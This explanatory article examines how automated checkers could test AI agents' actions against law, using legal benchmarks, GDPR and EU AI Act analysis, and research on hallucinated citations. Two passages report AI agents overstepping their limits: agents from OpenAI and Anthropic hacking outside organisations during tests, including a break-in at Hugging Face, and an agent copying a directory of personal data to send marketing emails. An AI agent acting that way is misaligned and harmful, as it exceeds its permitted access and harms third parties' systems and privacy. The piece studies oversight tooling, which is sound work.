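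Of STARA's remaining 46 false alarms, two cited a provision from the wrong state. The researchers classed the other 44 as reasoning errors, many of which involved expired rules. Michigan's code, for example, still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. A lookup by date would return this formula because it is part of the current code, so the checker also has to compare the date condition in the provision with the facts. Some of these errors are partly due to the benchmark's questions, which didn't specify whether expired rules should count.

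STARA also missed 69 provisions. In some cases the keyword filter had removed a provision with unusual wording. In others, such as some rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule was in an agency's regulations, which a search limited to statutes can't find. A checker for AI agents with the same limit would miss those rules too.

A checker has to work out the jurisdiction itself, whereas every LaborBench question names the state. It can get this wrong even when the GDPR clearly applies, as the Lyon emails show. The separate EU rules on electronic marketing are in a directive, which takes effect through each member state's own statutes, so the checker would need French law and possibly the laws of the recipients' countries. Covering many jurisdictions is also slow. STARA took about 3.3 hours per question to survey all fifty states, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at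 once.

### The AI Act's research exemption

In tests this summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and a search using a description of the hacks would probably find these duties. Whether the duties applied is now disputed in Brussels, and the answer depends on scope clauses about research and marketing, which have nothing to do with hacking.

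Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, traces the difficulty to three linked definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is anyone who places such a model on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Together, these definitions seem to exempt developers from the duties for models they have only tested internally.

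As adopted in 2024, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". That exception probably doesn't cover a test that reaches the real internet by accident, because Article 3 defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. To get this far, a checker would have to retrieve the exclusion, its exception, and the definition that limits the exception.

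The European Commission maintains that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run, as *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the research exemption covers testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that keeping a model in-house is not enough to escape the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that developers may not have to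 report similar incidents in future.

The answer could also differ from model to model. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, a research model used only inside the company had the "broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in. If another model involved was already on sale, the exclusion for research before marketing would be much harder to apply to it. A checker would therefore need the date each model went on the market, which no agent trace contains.

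A checker would also need the right version of the Act. Andrš links to a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, and the break-in happened earlier that month. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but the duties on developers had already applied for a year. A checker that confused the two dates would wrongly report that OpenAI had no duties in July.

The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and that a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expect investigations to open in December or January, and suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Until the Commission or a court settles the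 question, a checker should mark this condition as unknown and cite the disputed clauses, even if the language model gives one reading with high confidence.

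## Judging whether a provision's conditions are met

Once the earlier steps have put Article 14 of the GDPR and the articles on scope and definitions in the prompt, the model still has to compare each condition with the facts. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues explain in *GPBAM* (2026) that German law students learn to do this in a fixed order. For each condition in turn, the students state the question, define the legal requirement, apply the definition to the facts and draw a conclusion.

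Take the condition that the Lyon company did not collect the data from the recipients themselves. The agent copied a directory without contacting anybody listed in it, so the condition holds under the test from the Stockholm body camera case. The whole analysis looks like this:

| Condition | Facts | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The GDPR governs the act (Articles 2 and 3) | A company with an office in Lyon processed the data by computer | Yes |
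| The data are personal (Article 4) | Names and work addresses | Yes, except for shared addresses |
| The company is the controller (Article 4) | It decided why and how to use the addresses | Yes |
| The data came from somewhere other than the person | The agent copied a public directory | Yes |
| The deadline has passed | The company has already sent its first message | Yes |
| The company did not give the information | The email named neither the company nor the source | Yes, unless it had informed people earlier |
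| No exception applies | See below | Yes |

The company doesn't have to inform recipients who already have the information, but even past customers among the 4,000 who recognise the product wouldn't know that their address came from a directory. Informing people would have taken little effort, no law required the company to copy the directory, and professional secrecy doesn't cover entries that anybody can read. So the checker should report a violation of Article 14. It should add that this finding assumes nobody at the company had informed the recipients earlier, because the agent's trace can't confirm that.

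A violation requires all seven conditions to hold. Suppose a model judges each condition correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will recognise a true violation only 0.95⁷, or 70%, of the time. If an act is lawful because only one condition fails, the model raises a false alarm only when it gets that condition wrong and the other six right, which happens 0.05 × 0.95⁶, or 3.7%, of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, since one misread fact can cause errors on several conditions, but judging conditions separately should still generally produce more missed violations than false alarms for any one provision.

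### Naming the sections that apply

Researchers have more often tested a shorter task called statute prediction, in which a program reads the facts of a case and names the relevant statutes from a fixed list. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* also requires a short explanation of each choice, partly so that users can discard predictions whose explanations make no sense.

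*PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for this task, built from judgments of the Supreme Court of India. It has 1,623 cases and covers seven sections of the Indian Penal Code. Two legal experts per section extracted the facts of each case and marked the passages that made the section apply, 7,450 passages in all. A senior expert settled about 37% of the cases, mostly those in which the two had marked noticeably different text.

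The usual score for each section is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of that section that are right, and recall is the share of the cases under that section that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the F1 scores on the 332 test cases. InLegalBERT is a small model pretrained on Indian legal documents, which Adhikary and colleagues trained further on 1,132 of their own cases. DeepSeek is a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, and its prompt included a few worked examples. The other three models reasoned step by step and explained their answers.

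| Section | InLegalBERT | DeepSeek | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147, rioting | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 201, making evidence disappear | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 302, murder | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 376, rape | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 420, cheating | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 498A, cruelty to a wife | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
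| 506, criminal intimidation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Simple average | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Adhikary and colleagues report overall scores for three of these models (0.82 for InLegalBERT, 0.71 for DeepSeek and 0.75 for GPT-4) that differ somewhat from the averages of their own section scores. Whether DeepSeek or GPT-4 comes second depends on which average is used, so I wouldn't read much into that ranking.

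The prompt made a large difference. With only a description of each section and no examples, the large models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 overall. When prompted to explore many branching lines of reasoning, they scored only between 0.13 and 0.21. Every model did poorly on criminal intimidation, possibly because threats are often a minor detail in a story about something worse.

The small trained model did best, but its training covers only these seven sections. India replaced the code in July 2024, so a model trained on the old section numbers would cite repealed law for recent conduct.

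### The right section for the wrong reason

In one PROSLEX case, a hospital's chief medical officer accused a man of leading a group of "hooligans" who assaulted him and threatened other staff. GPT-4 correctly named section 147, on rioting. But it gave a passage describing a fight as its reason, while the experts had marked the accusation about the group.

Under Indian law, rioting requires force or violence by an assembly of at least five people with a common unlawful aim, so a fight alone isn't enough. The passage GPT-4 chose didn't establish these conditions, but F1 still counts the answer as fully correct. A model that treats a fight as sufficient will wrongly label a brawl between two people as rioting, so a checker's developers should test it on pairs of cases that differ in a single element.

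Expert ratings of the explanations don't resolve this worry. Legal experts rated 49 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 to 4, and GPT-4 averaged 3.91. They judged how well each explanation supported the predicted section, which is not quite the same as checking every element against the facts. At least one published rating also looks like a mistake, because it gave full marks to a sentence about compensation under a land acquisition law as an explanation for predicting the section on making evidence disappear.

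### The missing acquittals

The experts kept a case only if the court had upheld the section in question, and removed cases in which the section was at first applied but later rejected. This makes sense for collecting clear examples of each offence. But it means that PROSLEX can't measure the false alarm rate, which is

false alarm rate = lawful acts flagged / all lawful acts

because every case in the dataset involves at least one crime. The models can still lose points for naming rioting in a case that only involved murder. They never have to recognise that a story involves no offence at all, and the prompt asks which statutes are likely to apply without offering "none" as an answer. A program that accused everybody of something would lose nothing for it here.

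The rejected cases would have been the most useful for a checker. Someone charged with rioting and acquitted has usually done something that closely resembles rioting. Most of an AI agent's conduct is lawful, and the lawful acts that reach a checker's last step get there because they resemble violations.

### Tax cases with known answers

SARA, a benchmark for applying American tax law, does include the negative cases. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) took nine sections of the tax code and simplified them to refer only to one another. For each subsection they wrote two short stories, one in which it applies and one in which it doesn't, and a law professor checked that the stories were coherent and plausible. In a typical example, Alice married in 2012 and divorced in 2017, so the rule that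 a divorced person no longer counts as married does not apply to her in 2012.

There are 276 such yes-or-no questions, and another 100 about how much tax somebody owes. To answer them, a model has to work with dates, exceptions, cross-references and arithmetic. Some rules require applying a different rule with one of its numbers replaced.

Early language models did badly. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the strongest version of GPT-3 then available on 100 of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50. Its best score was 71. With the same kind of prompt but without the text of the statute, it scored as low as 38. In one case it correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother but placed her under the subparagraph on mothers and fathers instead of the next one, which covered stepmothers.

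Blair-Stanek and colleagues also invented a statute made of nonsense words, so that GPT-3 couldn't rely on memory. Subsection (b) defined one word and subsection (c) another, and only (c) mentioned a "portle". The prompt said that Alexis was a portle. GPT-3 restated all the definitions correctly but then wrongly answered that subsection (b) applied to Alexis.

Newer models mostly avoid these failures. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the statutes and asked them the SARA questions directly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 93.8%. Calculating the exact tax was harder. GPT-5.1 got it right 82.3% of the time and the older GPT-4o only 10.4%.

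The answer format a checker requires can matter as much as the model it uses. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) required models to return a single number on 91 of the tax calculations. GPT-5 mini, which reasons before answering, came within 10% of the correct tax in 96.7% of cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly in this setup, did so in 29.7% and 17.9%. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that the required format may have limited how much these two models could work through the arithmetic. A checker that accepts only "violation" or "no violation" from a model that doesn't reason first could have the same problem.

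### Turning the law into a program

Another way to apply a statute is to translate it into a programming language and let the computer draw the conclusions. Researchers have often used Prolog, a language in which a program consists of rules and facts. Someone then asks a question, and the Prolog engine searches for a proof. A simplified rule for Article 14 might be, with ← for "if":

must_inform(c, p) ← controller(c, d) ∧ personal_data(d, p) ∧ from_other_source(d, p) ∧ ¬exception(c, p)

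Here c is a company, p is a person and d is some data. A language model would translate the description of the Lyon emails into facts, such as controller(lyon_company, addresses), and the engine would apply the rule to them.

The engine's conclusion always follows from the rules and facts it received, with no condition or exception overlooked, and a lawyer can inspect each step. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) points out that a language model's written reasoning offers no such assurance, because it may not be how the model reached its answer. Holzenberger and colleagues translated all of SARA into Prolog by hand, and the program answered every question correctly.

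But the guarantee doesn't cover the translation. If a model wrongly records that the data came from the recipients, the engine will validly deduce that Article 14 doesn't apply. Holzenberger and colleagues warn that small mistakes can lead to "catastrophic failure". Missing facts are especially dangerous because Prolog's usual "not" treats anything the engine can't prove as false, unless the programmer adds "unknown" as a separate possibility.

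Jurayj and colleagues compared three methods on SARA's 100 tax calculations. In the first, the model read the statutes and calculated the tax. In the second, it translated both the statutes and the facts into Prolog, and the researchers counted a program that failed to run as no answer. In the third, the model received statutes already translated into Prolog by hand, along with five similar cases and their translations, and translated only the new facts. Each cell gives the number of correct answers, wrong answers and cases with no answer.

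| Model | Reads and calculates | Translates rules and facts | Translates facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Translating everything into a program cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 13, but mostly because it answered fewer questions. It got 20% of its 66 answers wrong, not much better than the 24% it got wrong by calculating directly. A program can run and still contain the wrong rule. With statutes translated by hand, GPT-5 got only 9 of 95 answers wrong.

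Accepting an answer only when two methods agreed reduced errors further. When GPT-4.1's own calculation had to match the result computed from its translated facts, it made no mistakes on the 47 cases it answered. It gave no answer in the other 53, which would leave human reviewers a lot of work.

Translating a country's statutes by hand would take an enormous amount of work, although some projects have done it for parts of the law, such as the French tax code. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, used language models instead. One program extracts the legal concepts, another drafts the rules, and others merge and check them. The system then tests the rules on training cases and revises them until it gets every case right. Models without special training in reasoning scored 76.4% on SARA's tax calculations with this method and 18.8% without it. Reasoning models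 reached 87.0% without it, so the method may mainly be useful for making cheaper models usable. It also needs training cases with known answers, which most statutes don't have.

### Testing for memorised answers

SARA has been on the internet since 2020, so its questions may be in newer models' training data. Researchers call this contamination. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for it by asking models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from among slightly reworded versions. After correcting for guessing, they estimated contamination at 91% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and 25% to 29% for GPT-4o.

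A model can recognise a question without having memorised its answer, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases and recalculated the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of yes-or-no questions involving numbers that were answered correctly before and after these changes. In the Prolog columns, the model translated the facts, and the researchers supplied hand-translated rules with the same changes.

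| Model | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 73 | 96 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 75 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 82 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 92 | 80 |

The newer models lost up to 25 points when they answered directly. Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered questions were harder than the originals, since their false statements gave an amount only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax. But harder questions should also have hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had the lowest contamination scores, and they didn't get worse. Memorisation therefore seems to explain at least some of the drop.

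The Prolog results are less impressive than they look. The researchers calculated the correct answers with the same hand-translated rules they gave the Prolog method, so that method couldn't get the rules wrong. GPT-4.1 still lost 10 points with it, and GPT-4o lost 12. The direct method also declined less on the exact tax calculations than on the yes-or-no questions, with GPT-5 falling only from 80% to 74%.

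On questions that didn't involve numbers, such as whether somebody counts as a dependent, GPT-5 scored 90% when it read the statute directly and 81% when it translated the facts into Prolog. Rewording the stories hardly changed either score. Most of the conditions in Article 14 don't involve numbers either, so a sensible checker would have the language model judge those from the text and use ordinary code for deadlines, amounts and combining the results.

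### Contradictory facts

Unlike SARA's stories, descriptions of an AI system's behavior are often incomplete or inconsistent. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak removed a necessary number from some cases and added a contradiction to others, for example by stating both that Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly and that they file separately. The models could decline to answer.

The four most accurate models declined to answer in 27% to 92% of the cases with a missing number, but in at most 15% of the cases with a contradiction. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they gave the answer to the original question, as if the added sentence weren't there.

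The same models detected far more of the contradictions, 75% to 83%, when a separate prompt asked them only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Refusing to answer whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by at most about five percentage points, so a checker could include this step with little loss of accuracy. If one part of a description states that the Lyon addresses came from a directory and another that people typed them into a form, the checker should stop before choosing between Articles 13 and 14.

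Asking for missing facts in the same way doesn't work as well. Across the models, the check flagged a missing fact in 80% of the unaltered cases, usually a detail that a strict reader could demand, such as the taxpayer's age. A checker that paused each time would rarely finish. It should ask about one condition at a time and request a fact only if the verdict depends on it.

### Finding the law and applying it

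When a checker gets a case wrong, its developers need to know whether the search failed or the model misapplied the provisions it had. The simplest test is to run the same cases with retrieved provisions and again with the correct ones supplied:

loss from search = score with correct provisions − score with retrieved provisions

remaining loss = perfect score − score with correct provisions

Zubaer and colleagues built GPBam, a German benchmark that allows this comparison. It has 81 practice cases for the state examination in public law. The facts average 924 words and cite about four provisions, while the reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52. A language model writes the complete legal opinion for each case, and three other models grade it against the reference solution from 0 to 100. The cases are private, and Zubaer and colleagues found no sign that any model had memorised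 the solutions.

Without retrieval, the 32 models they tested scored between 4.8 and 76.4. Claude Opus 5 came first and Gemini 3.7 Flash second with 67.1, and nothing else exceeded 44. Seven of the other models also wrote the essays with provisions in their prompts:

| Model | No provisions | Ordinary search | Best search | Correct provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
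| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 29.3 | 30.6 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 25.2 |
| Average | 30.4 | 29.9 | 31.5 | 34.4 |

The ordinary search combined embeddings with BM25 and supplied ten passages, which included 3.5% of the provisions the solutions cite. The best search supplied fifty passages, which included 23.9%. It also used a language model to name likely provisions from memory and followed the citations in short summaries of court decisions. For the last column, the researchers supplied the provisions the solutions cite, except for about 9% that weren't in their collection.

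By the formulas above, these models scored 2.9 points lower on average with the best search than with the correct provisions, and lost another 65.6 points for other reasons. Even with the correct provisions in the prompt, no model cited more than 41% of the provisions in the solutions. The models made some use of the provisions' text, since supplying only the names brought almost no gain in the three models tested that way.

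The grade covers completeness, structure and depth as well as legal reasoning, and a short but correct opinion would lose points, so 65.6 points don't by themselves show bad legal reasoning. No human examiner has graded the essays. The instructions also differed slightly between the versions with and without provisions, though the test with names alone suggests this mattered little. The two strongest models weren't in the retrieval test, so a stronger model might make better use of the correct text.

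An exam essay also needs more than statutes. Zubaer and colleagues looked for the technical terms that typically come up in such cases and found them in 0.39% of statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions. Lawyers learn from court decisions how to apply a provision, so a checker that retrieves only statutes has to rely on the model's memory of how provisions are applied.

The gap is smaller for narrow questions. On the American eviction questions from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini lost 6.3 points because of imperfect search and 22 for other reasons. A checker that tests one condition at a time has a task more like these questions than the German essays. But someone still has to notice every legal issue in a long trace, which is the skill the essays test. In both studies, a perfect search would have removed less than a quarter of the loss.

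### Words on which lawyers differ

Competent lawyers can disagree about whether some conditions are met. Statutes use words such as "reasonable" and "disproportionate" because legislators can't foresee every situation. Even ordinary words can be disputed. Blair-Stanek and colleagues cite *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables under a customs law. SARA largely avoids this problem because its creators chose and edited the rules to be clear, so a score of 95% on it doesn't imply similar accuracy on vague terms.

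Experts also disagree about the quality of legal reasoning. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many examiners marked the same law exam answers. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Marking an answer is different from deciding whether a provision's conditions are met, but examiners who disagree this much probably also disagree about some conditions.

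When lawyers disagree about whether a condition is met, there is a limit to how accurate a checker can be. Suppose 70% of competent lawyers would call a delay reasonable, and a benchmark takes its gold label from one lawyer chosen at random. A checker that always gives the majority answer will match the label in such cases 70% of the time, and no better model can raise that figure. The benchmark should record how several lawyers answered. A checker could then get credit for predicting that they would split, as they have over the AI Act's research exemption.

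A vague term can still have clear limits. Suppose the Lyon agent had copied the directory but not yet emailed anyone. Article 14 would require the company to inform people within a reasonable period, and within one month at the latest. After a month, ordinary code can report that the deadline has passed. Before that, whether the delay is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so the checker should report how long the company has waited and why, and leave the decision to a lawyer.

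## Invented and misused citations

The citation a checker gives with its verdict can be wrong in two ways. Suppose it reports that the Lyon company violated "Article 104 of the GDPR". The regulation has only 99 articles, so this is a hallucinated citation, a reference to a law or case that doesn't exist. If it instead cites Article 13 for the duty to tell people where their data came from, the article exists but doesn't contain that duty. This is a misgrounded citation, a reference to a real law or case that doesn't support the statement attached to it.

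A model that cites from memory produces article numbers by predicting likely text. Its training data contains many references to famous provisions and few to obscure ones, so for an obscure provision it may produce a plausible but wrong number. The citation is misgrounded if that number belongs to a real article and hallucinated if it doesn't. When the statute is real, most wrong numbers will probably be misgrounded. In the GDPR, for example, any wrong number from 1 to 99 belongs to a real article.

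With retrieval, the model can copy the article number from its prompt, so it is less likely to invent one. But it can still cite an article that doesn't apply because the search returned nothing better, or cite a retrieved article to support a conclusion it reached from memory.

### Invented court cases

Most research on these errors concerns American court decisions rather than statutes. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, who asked general-purpose models about federal court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Commercial legal research tools, which search a database before answering, did better in a later test. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) puts their hallucination rate at 17% to 33% of queries. The models are long out of date, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The figures also include other kinds of wrong answer besides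 invented cases.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

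The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so there is more to check even if the rate stays the same. GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and invented the fewest, so obscurity doesn't seem to explain why newer models do worse. GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so the study can't show whether the models of 2026 have improved.

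Invented cases have caused trouble in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support.

The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the problem, and a misgrounded citation is harder to notice than an invented one, so the mix of errors may be changing as well as the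 number.

Courts hold the people who file such documents responsible. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware recently found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules because a brief contained authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A company that relied on a checker's citations in court without looking them up would take the same risk.

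Models seem to hallucinate less about statutes than about court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate compared the laws and precedents that models quoted in their exam answers with the originals. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws. OpenAI's o3 had an overall rate of 34.7% with neither worked examples nor the text of the law in its prompt, 30.8% with examples, and 22.8% with both. Error rates from American case law therefore probably overstate how often a checker that cites only statutes would be wrong, especially if it has their text.

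### Looking up citations in the statute book

A second advantage of statutes is that a checker searches a closed list of them, so an ordinary program can look up every citation and reject any that isn't on the list. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) did this for Thai law in *NitiBench+*, using a collection of 106,041 sections in all their dated versions. They asked 33 models questions from 500 court cases and checked which of the sections the models cited were real.

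The best models hardly ever invented a section, even from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940, and between them they invented one. The weakest model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. Of the 19,815 invented citations across all 33 models, 16,209 were to laws that don't exist and 3,606 were to nonexistent sections of real laws.

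When the models could search the law, all 13 proprietary models and two open models from DeepSeek invented almost no citations. Six smaller models still invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of their citations, and most of those models rarely or never used the search tool. A developer should therefore check that the model searched, or put the retrieved provisions in its prompt automatically.

The lookup doesn't show whether a real section was the right one to cite. When proprietary models used the search tool, the court had relied on only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited. Courts don't cite every provision that applies, so the rest weren't all mistakes. In answers that cited all of the court's sections plus an even larger number of others, 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's.

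Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, separate invented citations from misused ones more clearly. They had 15 models answer 350 questions from memory and used GPT-5.4 to classify the 5,140 laws, articles and other norms that the models cited. GPT-5.4 classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but wrong, and 1.6% as non-existent. Perfectly checking whether each norm exists would therefore have caught about 80 bad citations and missed more than 2,300.

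Citation accuracy varied widely between the pooled models. GPT-5.4's citations were correct 90.3% of the time, and those of the worst model, Nemotron 49B, 23.1%. GPT-5.4 was also the grader, but a comparison with human scores suggests that it was somewhat harsher on its own answers than on most others. A legal team checked a sample of the cited norms individually. It agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation, and confirmed every bad citation that GPT-5.4 reported in the sample.

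Exact article numbers were especially difficult. Four of the ten hardest free-text questions asked which article of a 2022 law on conciliation covers some topic, such as the duties of conciliation centres. A checker given the text of the law shouldn't misremember article numbers, so its misgrounded citations would come mostly from choosing the wrong provisions or misreading them.

### When the list is incomplete

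A lookup is only as good as the list behind it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, tested this with 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law, 100 from each of four models. The list came from court decisions, so it contained a provision only if some decision in the collection had cited it. Ovcharov checked the same answers against two versions of the list, made about ten weeks apart:

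| | Older list | Newer list |
|---|---|---|
| Court citations used to build it | about 467,000 | about 331 million |
| Separate provisions listed | 21,736 | 316,899 |
| Apparent hallucination rate of the four models | 15% to 21% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

All 54 citations that the older list flagged as invented named real articles, so its apparent agreement with the early tests of commercial research tools was a coincidence. The newer list flagged four citations. Two gave article numbers beyond the end of the code, one named a real article that no decision in the collection had cited, and Ovcharov couldn't classify the last, which may have named a repealed provision.

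A little arithmetic explains the difference. If i is the share of citations that are invented and c is the share of the real ones that the list contains, then

reported rate = i + (1 − i) × (1 − c)

Suppose a model invents 1% of its citations and the list contains 85% of the real ones. The reported rate of invented citations is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15, or about 16%, nearly all of it due to gaps in the list. The ranking of the four models also changed between the two lists, and the differences between models weren't statistically significant with either. Once a list is nearly complete and the models are good, counting invented citations does very little to help a developer choose a model.

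The obvious remedy is to use the official statute book instead of a list compiled from court decisions. It should include repealed provisions with their dates, so that the program can report an outdated citation as outdated rather than invented. The program should also distinguish a provision that doesn't exist from one it can't find. Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out citations they couldn't check against their collection, such as those to ministerial regulations, so that a real law missing from the collection wouldn't count as hallucinated.

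Language models that check citations can mistake a genuine citation for an invented one when the case is missing from a database. Liu and colleagues tested such checkers on citations that included 132 genuine ones missing from CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of these as hallucinated. GPT-5, which more often looked for the case elsewhere, reported 25.0%.

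### Unsupported claims about real provisions

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined what models write when their prompts include retrieved provisions, in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They used 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code to test eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods (BM25 or the embedder E5) with one of four language models. They split each answer into individual claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if any claim contradicted the evidence or lacked support in it. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers.

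| Search and model | GDPR | Luxembourg civil code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 41.1 |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5 | 13.7 |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 did better with BM25 and GPT-4 did better with E5, so neither search method was consistently better. These models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

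Long answers make the figures look worse. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them were hallucinated. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ = 24%

which is close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues found. A checker that writes one sentence per condition has fewer chances to go wrong than one that writes an essay.

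A contradicted claim is worse than one that lacks support, so Das and colleagues counted contradictions separately. On the GDPR, between 5.3% and 24.1% of answers contained a contradicted claim. The figures for the civil code are harder to trust because, for four of the eight systems, more answers were counted as containing a contradicted claim than as containing a claim that was either contradicted or unsupported. That is impossible if the two counts came from the same labels.

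Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on 71 further GDPR questions written by a legal expert. All six hallucinated more often on questions with a false premise than on general ones. One false-premise question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 8 of 26 false-premise answers, compared with 5 of 32 general ones.

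The samples are small, but they suggest how to word a checker's prompt. The question "Which provision did the agent violate?" has a false premise whenever the agent did nothing wrong. It would be safer to ask whether a particular condition holds.

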